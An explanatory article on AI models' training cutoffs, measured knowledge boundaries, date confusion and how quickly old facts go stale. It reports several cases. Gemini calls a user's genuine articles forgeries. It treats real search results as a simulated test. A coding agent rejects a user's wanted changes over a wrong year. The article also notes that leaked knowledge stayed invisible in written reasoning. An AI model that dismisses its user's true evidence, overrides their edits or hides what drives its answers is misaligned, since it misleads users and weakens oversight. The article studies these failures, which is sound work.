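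A model may learn its cutoff date in post-training or get it from a system prompt. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a model that used its September 2021 cutoff to argue that later news articles could not have been in its pretraining data. The paper notes that the date may have come from finetuning data or a prompt that users couldn't see, so the argument may not reflect self-knowledge. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's apps give Claude up-to-date information that it doesn't get when developers use the model directly. The same model could therefore give different cutoffs depending on where it is used.

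### Finding the boundary with news questions

*LLMLagBench* contains 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, or about seven for each week. They were selected from some 8,400 that a language model drafted from about 80,000 news items. The selected questions are ones that nobody could reliably have answered before the event, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The prompt tells a model to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one, and its scores were close to those of two human raters.

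To find the boundary, the researchers ordered the scores by event date and used an algorithm to find the dates where the average score clearly changed. The algorithm applies a penalty for each division it makes, which keeps it from reacting to small fluctuations. xAI's Grok-4 averaged 1.67 until November 2024, then its average dropped twice within two months. Its refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77%.

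| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Drops in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
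| Mistral Medium 3 | none | December 2023 | February 2023, July 2024 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | none | November 2024 | February 2023, July 2024 |

The full results list the developer's cutoff date for 23 models. When asked, six gave the same month and the other 17 gave an earlier date. Claude Sonnet 4's answer was nine months earlier than the listed date and 11 months earlier than March 2025, when its training data ends according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. The answer from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was almost three years early.

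*LLMLagBench* suggests that two drops may reflect separate phases of training, but this is doubtful for the earlier drop. Twelve models from nine companies have their first drop between 12 and 26 February 2023, and so many developers are unlikely to have changed their training data at the same point. The questions may instead get harder from then on, so the last drop is probably the better estimate of where a model's knowledge ends.

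Even the last drop in scores can be misleading, because a refusal counts as a failure. A model that has learned to decline questions about events after a certain date will score badly on them whether or not it knows the answers. *TiEBe* (2025), a test of recall for notable world events, found that the model Sabiá-3 refused unusually often even when asked about events before its reported cutoff.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a case in which GPT-4o may have had knowledge from after its stated cutoff. The model gives October 2023 as its cutoff and denies knowing about anything later. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When a system prompt stated that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The paper cautions that newspapers were already discussing a visit in October,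 so the model may have guessed. If it did not guess, the cutoff date it had learned kept it from giving the correct answer the first time.

### Why self-reported cutoffs are often early

One proposed explanation is that training data contains little text about the last months before a cutoff. If a model's answer reflects how much training text covers each period, it will give a date that is too early. Ghosh and colleagues' counts of dated statements are evidence of this shortage, but they don't test whether it affects the cutoff a model gives.

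Some of the *LLMLagBench* results are hard to explain this way. If models infer their cutoffs from what they know, those that know about the same period should give similar dates. The two Mistral models have drops in the same months, but the cutoffs they give are 11 months apart. Three DeepSeek models all have their last drop in July 2024, but they give cutoffs of September 2023, October 2023 and July 2024. Thin coverage also seems more likely to cause an error of months than the two years between gpt-oss-120b's answer and its measured boundary.

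Another explanation is that models repeat a date from their post-training examples. The closest experimental evidence comes from van Adrichem and colleagues, who retrained models on shifted years but asked them for the current year, not for a cutoff. A similar experiment could test this explanation by changing only the cutoff dates in the post-training dialogues and leaving the pretraining text alone.

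Models may also repeat other models' cutoff dates. September 2021 was the reported cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Both gpt-oss models and OpenChat 3.5 gave the same date, and Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes did. ChatGPT's replies often mentioned its cutoff, and many people posted those replies online, so newer models could plausibly have learned the date from them, though this is untested. *LLMLagBench* proposes two other explanations for gpt-oss-120b but tests neither. OpenAI may have trained the model to be cautious about what it claims to know, or the model may be poor at assessing itself.

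Newer models may still misstate their cutoffs. In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, someone reports that GPT-5.5 gave its cutoff as June 2024. The technology magazine Stuff lists the model's cutoff as 1 December 2025. One user's report is weak evidence, and a reply in the thread suggests that the June 2024 date may have come from a system prompt.

### Testing claims fact by fact

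*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell which individual facts they know, whereas a self-reported cutoff is a single statement about everything a model knows. Its benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 dated facts about the United States from January 1999 to September 2026. They consist of 1,353 monthly economic figures, such as inflation and mortgage rates, 540 month-end share prices and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The researchers scored answers against the figures published at the time, ignoring later revisions.

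Each fact has four multiple-choice prompts with the same candidate values. The first asks for the value, such as whether inflation in June 2023 was 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% or 3.4%. The second asks the model to recall the value and lists each candidate twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and the candidate as a best guess, so a single choice gives both an answer and a claim about whether the model knows it. The third has the same structure but asks for a prediction. The fourth adds an instruction to answer as if it were the last day of the month before.

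A model could answer many of these questions without remembering anything. Repeating the previous month's figure would give the right option for 47% of the numerical facts, so Qian and colleagues left those facts out when measuring knowledge. Because the Federal Reserve kept its rate unchanged in 78% of months, they measured accuracy separately for rises, cuts and no change, then averaged the three, so that always answering "unchanged" scores only a third. These controls leave 1,340 facts, on which guessing would score about 27%.

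They placed a model's knowledge boundary where its accuracy falls halfway from its earlier level to chance. If B is its accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020 and C is the chance score of 0.27, the threshold is

T = C + ½(B − C)

A model that was right 67% of the time on those years would have a threshold of 47%. Its boundary is the last quarter in which its two-quarter average accuracy stays above that threshold. The claim boundary is the last quarter in which the share of facts it claims to know stays above half its 2015 to 2020 level.

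| Model | Knowledge boundary | Claim boundary | Model's own answer | Developer's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | July–September 2024 | July–September 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | July–September 2024 | October–December 2024 | July 2024 | none |
| GPT-4o | January–March 2023 | April–June 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | April–June 2021 | January–March 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

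GPT-5's four dates nearly agree, so self-reported cutoffs aren't always early. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but the model still claimed knowledge of the next seven quarters. That result hardly changed when Qian and colleagues used a lower threshold, but the gap between GPT-4o's two boundaries grew from one quarter to six.

*LLMLagBench* put Llama 3.3 70B's last drop at September 2023, more than two years after the boundary that FinDendro found. The two tests cover different kinds of facts. Thousands of pages may report a famous shooting, but few give a particular company's share price on the last day of a month. A model can have a different knowledge boundary for each kind of fact, just as it can have a different effective cutoff for each source, so it couldn't describe them all with one date even if it had perfect self-knowledge.

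Some tests measure something between a knowledge boundary and a claim boundary. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) asked models 20 times for the market outcome that followed a given date. It set each model's boundary at the last month for which the model gave an outcome more than a tenth of the time. Among seven models with a cutoff date stated by the developer, the boundary was three to eight months before that date for five, on it for one and a month after it for one. GPT-5.5's boundary was June 2025, six months before the developer's date. But the method checks accuracy only across all the earlier months combined, so the boundary shows where a model stops offering answers more than where its answers stop being correct.

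### Underclaiming and overclaiming

GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the full set of 2,226 facts. These percentages aren't strictly comparable because they cover different sets. A more informative comparison is between the facts it claimed to know, of which it got 95% right, and those it said it didn't know, of which it got 61% right.

The 61% includes facts from after GPT-5's knowledge boundary, where it disclaimed everything and was right 33% of the time. Before the boundary, it disclaimed 46% of the facts and was right on 75% of those. Suppose it recognised the correct value for a share k of these earlier facts and got the rest right at the later rate of 33%. Then

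0.75 = k + 0.33(1 − k)

and k is about 0.63. So GPT-5 seems to have had some useful memory of nearly two-thirds of the earlier facts it disclaimed. For instance, it denied knowing Intel's share price at the end of January 2021 and offered 55.51 dollars as a guess, which was exactly right.

The models may underclaim partly because they apply a strict standard to the word "know". The wrong options differ from the right one by about a typical month's change, so a rough memory might be enough to choose between them. A person who could pick the right share price three times in four might also not claim to know it to the cent. GPT-5 underclaimed most on share prices, claiming to know 5% of them but getting 59% right. All four large models' claims were much closer to their accuracy for Federal Reserve decisions.

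Other models overclaim, meaning that they claim knowledge they lack. Llama 3.3 70B claimed to know 48% of the facts and was right on 58% of those. Two smaller Qwen models claimed about 70% and did only slightly better than guessing. Making all these models more cautious would reduce overclaiming in Llama and Qwen, but GPT-5 would disclaim even more facts that it gets right.

The facts a model claims to know should also be the ones it gets right. Qian and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on facts it said it knew and facts it said it didn't. They compared facts from the same period, so that a model would get no credit just for claiming to know older facts but not newer ones. Accuracy was higher on the claimed facts by 39 percentage points for GPT-4o, 28 for Llama, 18 for GPT-5 and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-4o claimed to know only 20% of facts and got 50% of the controlled ones right,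 but its claims were the best guide among the four models to which answers to trust.

The same model can understate its cutoff and also answer questions beyond its knowledge. Gpt-oss-120b gives a cutoff two years before the boundary measured in *LLMLagBench*, but it refused only 32% of questions about events after that boundary and usually got the others wrong. Such a model might state a 2021 cutoff and then invent a result for a 2024 election. A user who believed that cutoff might also reject a correct answer about 2022.

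### Answering as of an earlier date

These faults matter to researchers who test whether models can forecast events. Waiting for future events takes months or years, so researchers often ask about past events instead. The test is fair only if the model doesn't already know the outcome.

Choosing events from after the reported cutoff helps, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that developers publish this date to tell users when answers may become unreliable. It recommends leaving a margin of a few months. Using events from after the model's release is safer, though a system prompt can still add later news.

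FinDendro's fourth prompt adds a past date to the prediction question and tells the model to answer as of that date. This cut the share of facts GPT-5 claimed to know from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama's share fell from 63% to zero, and its accuracy stayed at 41%. DeepSeek-V3.2's share rose from 37% to 46%, again with almost no change in accuracy.

GPT-5's denials aren't necessarily mistakes here, because the prompt asks it to answer as if it were 31 May 2023, when nobody knew June's inflation figure. But it still chooses the right figure far more often than a forecaster could, and a researcher would mistake this for forecasting skill.

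Other studies of prompted cutoffs report more success, partly because they measure something easier. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* counts a prompt as successful on factual questions if the model switches from its usual answer to the one that fits the earlier date. It also tests definitions of words whose meanings have changed, and reports a success rate of about 70%. For example, with a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. A model can pass these tests by using its later knowledge to work out what to leave out.

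*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* tested Llama 3.3 70B on 900 historical events that the model could date correctly. It gave the model a cutoff no later than the year of each event and asked whether the event had ever occurred, so the right answer was no. With a plain instruction, the model answered correctly 72% of the time on average. Having it first restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts raised this to 89.5%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning often made results worse on questions about an event's indirect effects. It cut GPT-4o's success rate on these from about 50% to 25%, perhaps because the model brings up facts from after the cutoff while reasoning and then relies on them.

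Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models about 470 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. They scored each forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. If the instruction had worked, models would have done equally well on questions resolved before and after their cutoffs, but it closed only 48% of the difference.

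The later questions might be harder, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff they assumed was after those events, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, with an earlier cutoff, scored 0.204, although the two models did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen. This is good evidence of leaked knowledge, but it depends on DeepSeek's true cutoff, and Qian and colleagues found that the model's knowledge of financial figures ended just before late 2024.

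Li and colleagues also checked the reasoning that models wrote before their forecasts. In models trained to reason, 98.8% of these texts contained no reference to anything after the stated date. But the difference between earlier and later questions was larger in these models (0.097) than in the others (0.067), so a researcher who read only the reasoning would have missed the leak.

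## When a model rejects evidence that time has passed

When a user tells a model the true date, which is later than anything in its training text, the model sometimes replies that the date is wrong and that the evidence for it is fake. Researchers have the opposite problem when they tell a model to answer as if it were 2023, because they want it to set aside what it learned about later years.

The best-known case is from 17 November 2025, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its public release. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Karpathy's account in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. When Karpathy said it was 2025, the model answered that he must be tricking it or playing an elaborate joke. He gave it articles and images from that year. The model called them all fake, accused him of making them with generative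 AI, and listed the "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries. When he gave it Google Image Search results, it pointed to tiny details in the thumbnails as signs of forgery.

Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and reversed its position. According to BusinessGhana, it wrote "My internal clock was wrong" and confirmed the headlines he had given it.

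This is one person's account of one conversation, and Karpathy thought he might have had an earlier version with a "stale system prompt". If that prompt gave a date in 2024, the model had some reason to trust it over a user. But an outdated prompt wouldn't justify the "dead giveaways" that the model listed, because the material was genuine and none of those details were signs of forgery.

### Real search results described as fiction

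Turning on search doesn't always prevent the problem. Jeff Kaufman's *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, published on 12 February 2026, gives examples of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. In each, the model had real search results or was about to look for some.

Kaufman first asked who leads the US Department of War, and the model correctly named Pete Hegseth. But it reasoned that news snippets from 2026 mentioning a second Trump term were a sign of "alternate reality or satire". When he asked for the leading language models, it called GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 fictional in its reasoning, though both existed. After a question about the vice president hosting a talk show, it concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing it. When he asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered whether the system clock was wrong or he was requesting predictions,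 then assumed that he wanted a forecast written as current news.

Kaufman says the model nearly always reaches a reasonable answer but uses a lot of time and tokens to get there. In the talk-show example, it decided to answer from the search results as if they were real, which was right even if it couldn't rule out a test.

Two users of Google's developer forum report worse outcomes. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, raoul describes giving the model a picture of a log dated 2026. The model treated the date as a bug, tried to fix it, and rejected the changes raoul wanted. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a coding agent offered to add references to a user's website and supplied links that didn't work. It then gave its reasons for treating 2026 as the future. These individual complaints don't show how common such failures are, but they suggest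 that a wrong year can do more damage when a model is editing someone's work than when it is answering a question with search results available.

### Where the date confusion comes from

Google DeepMind's interpretability team searched post-training examples for the cause of date confusion, which they defined as a model's doubt, in either its reasoning or its answer, that the year is 2026. Josh Engels posted the results on 14 June 2026 as *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail*. SFT stands for supervised finetuning, which trains a model on example responses. The team gave the model 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026, and used another model to judge what share of the responses expressed this doubt.

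The main experiment started with a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. The researchers chose 10,000 prompts at random from the post-training data of Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't show date confusion, and trained separate copies of Gemini on the same prompts with different responses. One copy learned from the original responses, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. The others learned from responses by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

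The copy trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses showed date confusion, and the copy trained on Olmo's did not. The base model and the prompts were the same, so the responses must account for the difference. Across the three copies trained on a single teacher's responses, the student's rate of date confusion tended to follow the teacher's but was always lower. When the team mixed Gemini's and Olmo's responses at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share.

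The team then looked at the 734 prompts for which Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date. Training on Gemini's responses to these prompts and Olmo's to the rest was enough to produce date confusion, and swapping the two sources removed it. But deleting the 734 prompts and training on Gemini's responses to the rest had almost no effect on the confusion.

Similarly, van Adrichem and colleagues' model still gave a consistent year after they removed the dialogues that contained years. Deleting examples doesn't teach a model any other way to treat dates. Google DeepMind suggests that doubting the date fits the character of Gemini's other responses, so a model that learns from those acquires the doubt as well. The model may also generalise from mild examples that the filter missed. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, but they favour replacing the bad examples over deleting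 them.

Date confusion could also come from a broader tendency to suspect tests. The team checked something close to this by swapping the two responses to each of 2,327 prompts where either response mentioned a possible simulation. The swap affected date confusion no more than they would expect from the number of prompts involved, which is some evidence that general suspicion isn't the main cause.

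None of this explains how the Gemini models first acquired the trait. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that Gemini models given only supervised finetuning behaved much like the released versions on a range of safety tests. If developers use one generation's responses to train the next, date confusion could persist through several generations.

Newer models still rejected evidence that time had passed in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the teacher in the experiment, did so more often than the student model it trained. The problem is not limited to Gemini. In a comment on Google DeepMind's study, a reader reports a quick test in which Google's open models Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 also disbelieved dates, but not much more than Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 did. These tests do not show whether models released since mid-2026 have the same fault.

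### The gap a model should expect

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that a model's release date is a strict upper limit on its cutoff. Anyone using a publicly released model is therefore using it after its cutoff, and only the length of the gap is uncertain.

Suppose a developer releases a model 9 months after its cutoff and people use it evenly for the next 18 months. The gap between cutoff and use then ranges from 9 to 27 months, with an average of 18. The share of uses in which it exceeds a year is

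(27 − 12) / (27 − 9) = 15/18 ≈ 83%

A nine-month delay between cutoff and release is about right for Gemini 3. Tabbit, a site that reproduces Google's advice to developers, gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3 Flash. If the Gemini 3 model whose release Fortune (2025) reported on 18 November 2025 has the same cutoff, the gap was about ten months at release. Other developers have been quicker, with delays of about four months for Claude Sonnet 4, seven for Claude 3 Opus and eight for Cohere's Command A, going by the dates in *LLMLagBench*. With a four-month delay, the gap would exceed a year in 10/18 of uses, or 56%. These figures would be lower if use were concentrated soon after release, and higher if the model stayed in service longer.

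If people used Gemini 3 evenly for 18 months from its release, the year would be 2025 in about 8% of uses, 2026 in 67%, 2027 in 25%, and never 2024. A model that had learned this pattern should treat a date in 2026 as plausible, even if all its information about the world came from earlier.

### How a low prior makes true evidence look forged

Bayes' rule shows how much the starting assumption matters. Suppose the Eastmere model's training data ends in December 2023, and a user pastes in a genuine notice of the result of the town's election in May 2025. Let L mean that the election has already happened, and N that it hasn't. If N is true, the notice must be an invention. Bayes' rule gives the odds of L after the model has received the notice:

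P(L | notice) / P(N | notice) = P(L) / P(N) × P(notice | L) / P(notice | N)

P(L) is the prior, the probability of L before the notice arrives. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability that a user pastes in such a notice after the election divided by the probability that a user pastes in an invented one before it. Suppose this ratio is 100. The end of May 2025 is 17 months after the cutoff. If use is spread evenly, as assumed, 10/18 of uses come later than that, so P(L) is 56% and the prior odds are 1.25 to 1. The notice raises the odds to 125 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

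If a model gives L a prior of 1 in 10,000, the same notice raises the odds of L only to about 1 in 100, so the model should be 99% confident that the notice is fake. The table also shows the results for a likelihood ratio of only 10, which would apply if invented notices were more common. It doesn't account for notices forged after the election.

| Prior that the election has happened | After the notice, with a ratio of 100 | After the notice, with a ratio of 10 |
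|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% |
| 56% | 99% | 93% |

The rule describes what someone with a given prior ought to conclude, not how Gemini computes its answers. The DeepMind experiments suggest that Gemini may simply have learned to write doubtful responses. But the rule still helps identify what is wrong with those responses.

A thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), contains a clear example. On 3 April 2025, a user told the model the date. Its reasoning listed four explanations: the user had made a typo, sincerely believed it was 2025, was testing the model, or had a computer with the wrong date. The list left out the possibility that the model's own information might be a year old. Omitting the true explanation is equivalent to giving it a prior probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

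Bayes' rule also suggests why Karpathy's further articles and images didn't help. Ten independent sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 100, would overwhelm almost any prior. But someone willing to forge one article would probably forge more. If a model already assigns a high probability to a trick, a forger is about as likely as an honest user to supply a second article. That article's likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so it adds little evidence, much like a web page that copies an existing report.

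Search results should count for more, because most users can't control what dozens of unrelated websites publish. A model therefore has good reason to change its answer when search is turned on, as Gemini 3 did for Karpathy. However, in the examples Kaufman published, the reasoning suggested that the search results themselves might be simulated. A tester who invents all the results can make them agree, so their agreement no longer rules out a test. The only protection is to start with a reasonable estimate of how often such tests happen compared with ordinary use.

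In the talk-show example, Gemini even took the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as evidence that it was being tested. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) point out in *The Date You Didn't Set* that the software that formats prompts for many recent open models automatically adds the date from the computer's clock. A model should therefore expect a plausible date in ordinary use, and seeing one is evidence against a test.

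### When suspicion is justified

Some of the dates given to models are false. Zahran and colleagues gave models dates from other centuries, including one in the year 3846, to see how much the models' answers would change. They also tested 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, which a misconfigured clock can produce. A model that accepted all of these dates would usually have been wrong about the present, though the researchers may have wanted it to accept them.

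Users also paste in novels, forecasts, satire and forged news. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that if a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by stating that crabs are fictional, the model may go back to what it learned in training. This is often useful because the prompt is false, as in the crab example. But a prompt that names a new mayor also contradicts the training text, and it may be correct. The guide recommends telling the model that the supplied context is the only source of truth. With that instruction, the model would use a genuine election notice, but also a forged one.

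A model can doubt a document without doubting the current date. Suppose someone forges a news story, dated March 2026, saying that the police have arrested Paul Odell. The arrest may be invented even though it really is 2026, and a model could look for other reports of it without first deciding that 2026 is in the future. Gemini's reasoning often conflates the two questions, treating surprising news as evidence against the date, although anyone who has seen no news for a year should expect some surprises. Whether it is reasonable to deny an event merely because one has not heard of it depends partly on how reliably such news would have arrived.

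### What should settle the date

A model without access to a clock can begin by comparing the date in its prompt with its training cutoff. If the date is one or two years after the cutoff, the model should accept it unless there is specific evidence of a mistake, because models are ordinarily used that long after their cutoff. A date before the cutoff, such as 1970 or 2000 for any current model, can't be the real present, because the model was trained on later text. Good explanations for such a date include a wrong clock, a test or a piece of fiction. The year 3846 is also implausible, because nobody is likely to be using the same model 18 centuries later.

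If the prompt gives no date, dated documents can set a lower limit on the current date. A genuine article from March 2026 shows that it is at least March 2026. People often paste in old articles, so one from 2023 doesn't show that it is still 2023. The model should look for the latest date it has good reason to trust, rather than the most common date in its input. Several unrelated websites with recent dates are better evidence than several documents from one user, but a single article is still enough if the model's prior estimate of the date is reasonable.

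Google's advice, as Tabbit reproduces it, includes reminding the model that it is 2026 and that its knowledge ends in January 2025. With both dates, the model can work out how much time its knowledge is missing, and that unfamiliar news may be real but too recent for its training data. Developers who copy the reminder need to keep the year current, or the prompt will itself become outdated testimony.

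A model can estimate the date even when its input contains none. Adding the average gap of 18 months to a cutoff of January 2025 gives the middle of 2026. Models often state a cutoff that is too early, and estimates based on it will tend to be too early as well, so the cutoff date given by the developer is a better starting point. The estimate is uncertain by at least nine months either way, so the model can conclude that the year is probably 2026, but not whether a permit that expires in August is still valid.

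## How likely an old report is still to be true

A model with an estimate of today's date can work out how old a report is, but reports of the same age can differ greatly in how likely they are to still be true. In 2026, a 2016 page naming the capital of France is almost certainly still right, while a share price from the same day is almost certainly out of date, because the two facts have different rates of change, meaning different chances of becoming false in a given period.

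The rates in this table are rough assumptions that show the contrast. The percentages follow from them by the persistence formula below.

| Fact | Assumed rate per year | True after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's capital city | 0.001 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% |
| A recommendation in a drug guideline | 0.1 | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| The holder of a local office | 0.2 | 82% | 55% | 14% |
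| A share price to the cent | 250 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The rate also depends on how exact the claim is. "The shares cost 55.51 dollars" may be false within a minute, while "the shares cost between 40 and 70 dollars" may stay true for months. Similarly, a guideline can still recommend a drug after the recommended dose changes.

Published records show how often some facts change. In Qian and colleagues' data, the Federal Reserve left its interest rate unchanged in 78% of months. If every month had the same chance of a change, the interest rate would change about 0.25 times a month, or 3 times a year, and only about one year in 20 would pass without a change.

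### The persistence formula

Let λ be the rate of change and t the gap between the writing of a report and its use. Divide the gap into n short steps. The chance that the fact survives one step is 1 − λt/n, and the chance that it survives all of them is (1 − λt/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the steps get shorter, this approaches

P(still true after t) = exp(−λt)

If facts of a certain kind stop being true at a constant rate λ of 0.2 a year, they last five years on average (1/λ), and half of them are no longer true after about three and a half years.

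Computer scientists used this formula in the 1980s to help robots plan. *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans* (McDermott, 1982) had analysed the persistence of facts in formal logic, and most planning programs followed a default rule that a fact stays true until something makes it false. *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection* (Dean and Kanazawa, 1989) illustrates the problem with this rule using a commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train. The commuter can easily predict that the newspaper won't be there on the next ride, but probably can't predict who will remove it or when. A program that needs a particular event to end a fact will predict that the newspaper stays on the train forever. *A model for reasoning about persistence and causation* (1989) describes the general problem: an agent has to believe that something persists indefinitely only because it can't infer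 with certainty anything that would end it. A language model that still names a former mayor may have a similar problem if nothing in its corpus reports the end of the mayor's term.

Dean and Kanazawa replaced the default rule with a separate survivor function for each kind of fact. The function gives the probability that the fact still holds after a given time. In their illustration, the probability that a truck is still waiting at a factory dock falls by 5% every 15 minutes. That is a rate of about 0.2 an hour, so a truck has about a 54% chance of still being there after three hours. A constant rate is convenient because the robot only needs to know when somebody last saw the truck, not when it arrived. A constant rate often suits old reports too, since an article that names a headteacher rarely gives the date of her appointment.

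Even a rough estimate of how quickly a fact changes can reveal a bad answer. In a study by public broadcasters, EBU and BBC journalists found that Microsoft's Copilot had described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, citing a BBC article from 2006. If such trials last two years on average, the chance that this one was still running 19 years later is below 1 in 10,000. Another trial might have begun since, but an article from 2006 isn't evidence of that.

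### Elections, reversals and unknown rates

Dean and Kanazawa's program learns a survivor function by recording how long each instance of a fact lasted. With n instances, the estimate starts at 1 and drops by 1/n at each recorded duration. Suppose five past mayors of Eastmere served 1, 4, 4, 8 and 8 years. Their average is five years, which gives a rate of 0.2. At that rate, the persistence formula gives about a 45% chance that a mayor is still in office both just before and just after the four-year mark. But 80% of the five were in office just before that mark and 40% just after it, so the formula's estimate is far too low for a mayor who is finishing a first term.

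An abrupt drop like this is a sign that the program has left out an event. At the factory, the event might be an announcement that the dock will close in 15 minutes, and in Eastmere it is the election held every four years. Dean and Kanazawa include a known event by multiplying the survival probability by the chance that the event hasn't yet ended the fact. They warn that this can count the same changes twice. The rate of 0.2 already includes mayors who left at elections, so anyone who adds elections separately needs a lower rate for the time in between. Only one of the five mayors left mid-term in a combined 25 years of service, which suggests a rate of 0.04. If an article from June 2021 names Odell as mayor and the next election is due in May 2025, the chance that he is still in office in January 2024 is about 90% at the lower rate and 60% at the higher one.

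Changes can also come in clusters that don't follow a schedule. The Federal Reserve held its interest rate near zero for seven years from December 2008, although it changes the rate often enough on average that even one year without a change would be unusual. A single event can change many facts at once, as Vietnam's administrative reform did. If one address from before the reform turns out to be wrong, others from that time become more doubtful too.

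Some facts change and then change back. Suppose Eastmere's bridge closes twice a year on average, for about five weeks each time, and a three-year-old report describes it as open. The chance that it has stayed open ever since is exp(−6), or about 0.2%. A user who wants to cross it only cares whether it is open now. If μ is the rate at which a closed bridge reopens, about 10 a year here, the probability is

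P(open after t) = μ/(λ + μ) + λ/(λ + μ) × exp(−(λ + μ)t)

After three years the last term is almost zero, which leaves 10/12, or 83%, the share of the time that the bridge is open. The old report no longer affects the answer, but the bridge is still probably open.

The rate itself is usually uncertain. Suppose an office changes hands at a rate of either 0.05 or 0.35 a year, and each is equally likely. At the average rate of 0.2, a ten-year-old report would have a 14% chance of still being true. Averaging the report's chances under the two rates instead gives 32%, nearly all of it from the slower rate. Uncertainty about the rate therefore makes very old reports more credible than they would be at the average rate, because facts that stay true for a long time are mostly slow-changing ones.

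### Whether news of a change would have arrived

Cambridge Blog's *Knowledge and Newspapers* (2020) describes someone who saw Sally go into a cafeteria and tells a colleague that she is there. Two possible doubts are how long ago she went in and whether the speaker would have noticed her leaving. The persistence formula accounts only for the elapsed time. Someone who has watched the door since can be much more confident that Sally is still there than someone who has been in a meeting, even if both saw her go in at the same moment.

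For news, coverage is the counterpart of watching the door. It is how reliably a change in the world would have reached a person or model through its sources. Good coverage supports the reasoning in the title of Goldberg's *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). In *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, Bayruns García explains Goldberg's account with the example of Victoria, who works in Manhattan. She overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States, and rejects the claim because she has seen nothing about it in the news.

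Goldberg sets five conditions for such a belief to be reliable enough to count as knowledge:

1. Some person or organisation is disposed to report on matters of this kind.
2. That source reliably uncovers and publishes them.
3. Enough time has passed for it to do so.
4. The hearer has not come across any such report.
5. The hearer would have come across a report if the source had published one.

The time needed depends on the subject. Victoria might expect news of a war within an hour, but news of a new headteacher in Eastmere could take weeks to appear online. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, combine the first three conditions into one and agree with Axel Gelfert that news must also spread beyond the source that first finds it. For example, a national agency may depend on a global one, which depends on a reporter in the field.

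News reaches a language model through a longer chain of steps. Suppose the Eastmere newspaper has a 95% chance of reporting that the school has a new head, a developer has an 80% chance of collecting the article, and a model has a 50% chance of learning the name from one article. Coverage is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 38%. It would be much higher for a famous appointment because thousands of pages would report it.

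Goldberg's critics and successors have mostly argued about how far coverage extends. Bayruns García describes Jim, a white worker in 1980s Detroit, who hears that the police routinely stop Black drivers without good reason. Jim rejects the claim because he thinks the *Detroit Free Press* would have reported it. The claim is true, and he hadn't heard it before because of racial injustice in his society. Goldberg recognises a milder version of the problem in a column for *Illinois Times*. A friend denied that extreme world poverty had fallen greatly over the previous two decades, saying he would have heard about it. Not hearing that a sports team had traded its star player would have been good evidence that it hadn't, but newspapers had paid relatively little attention to poverty.

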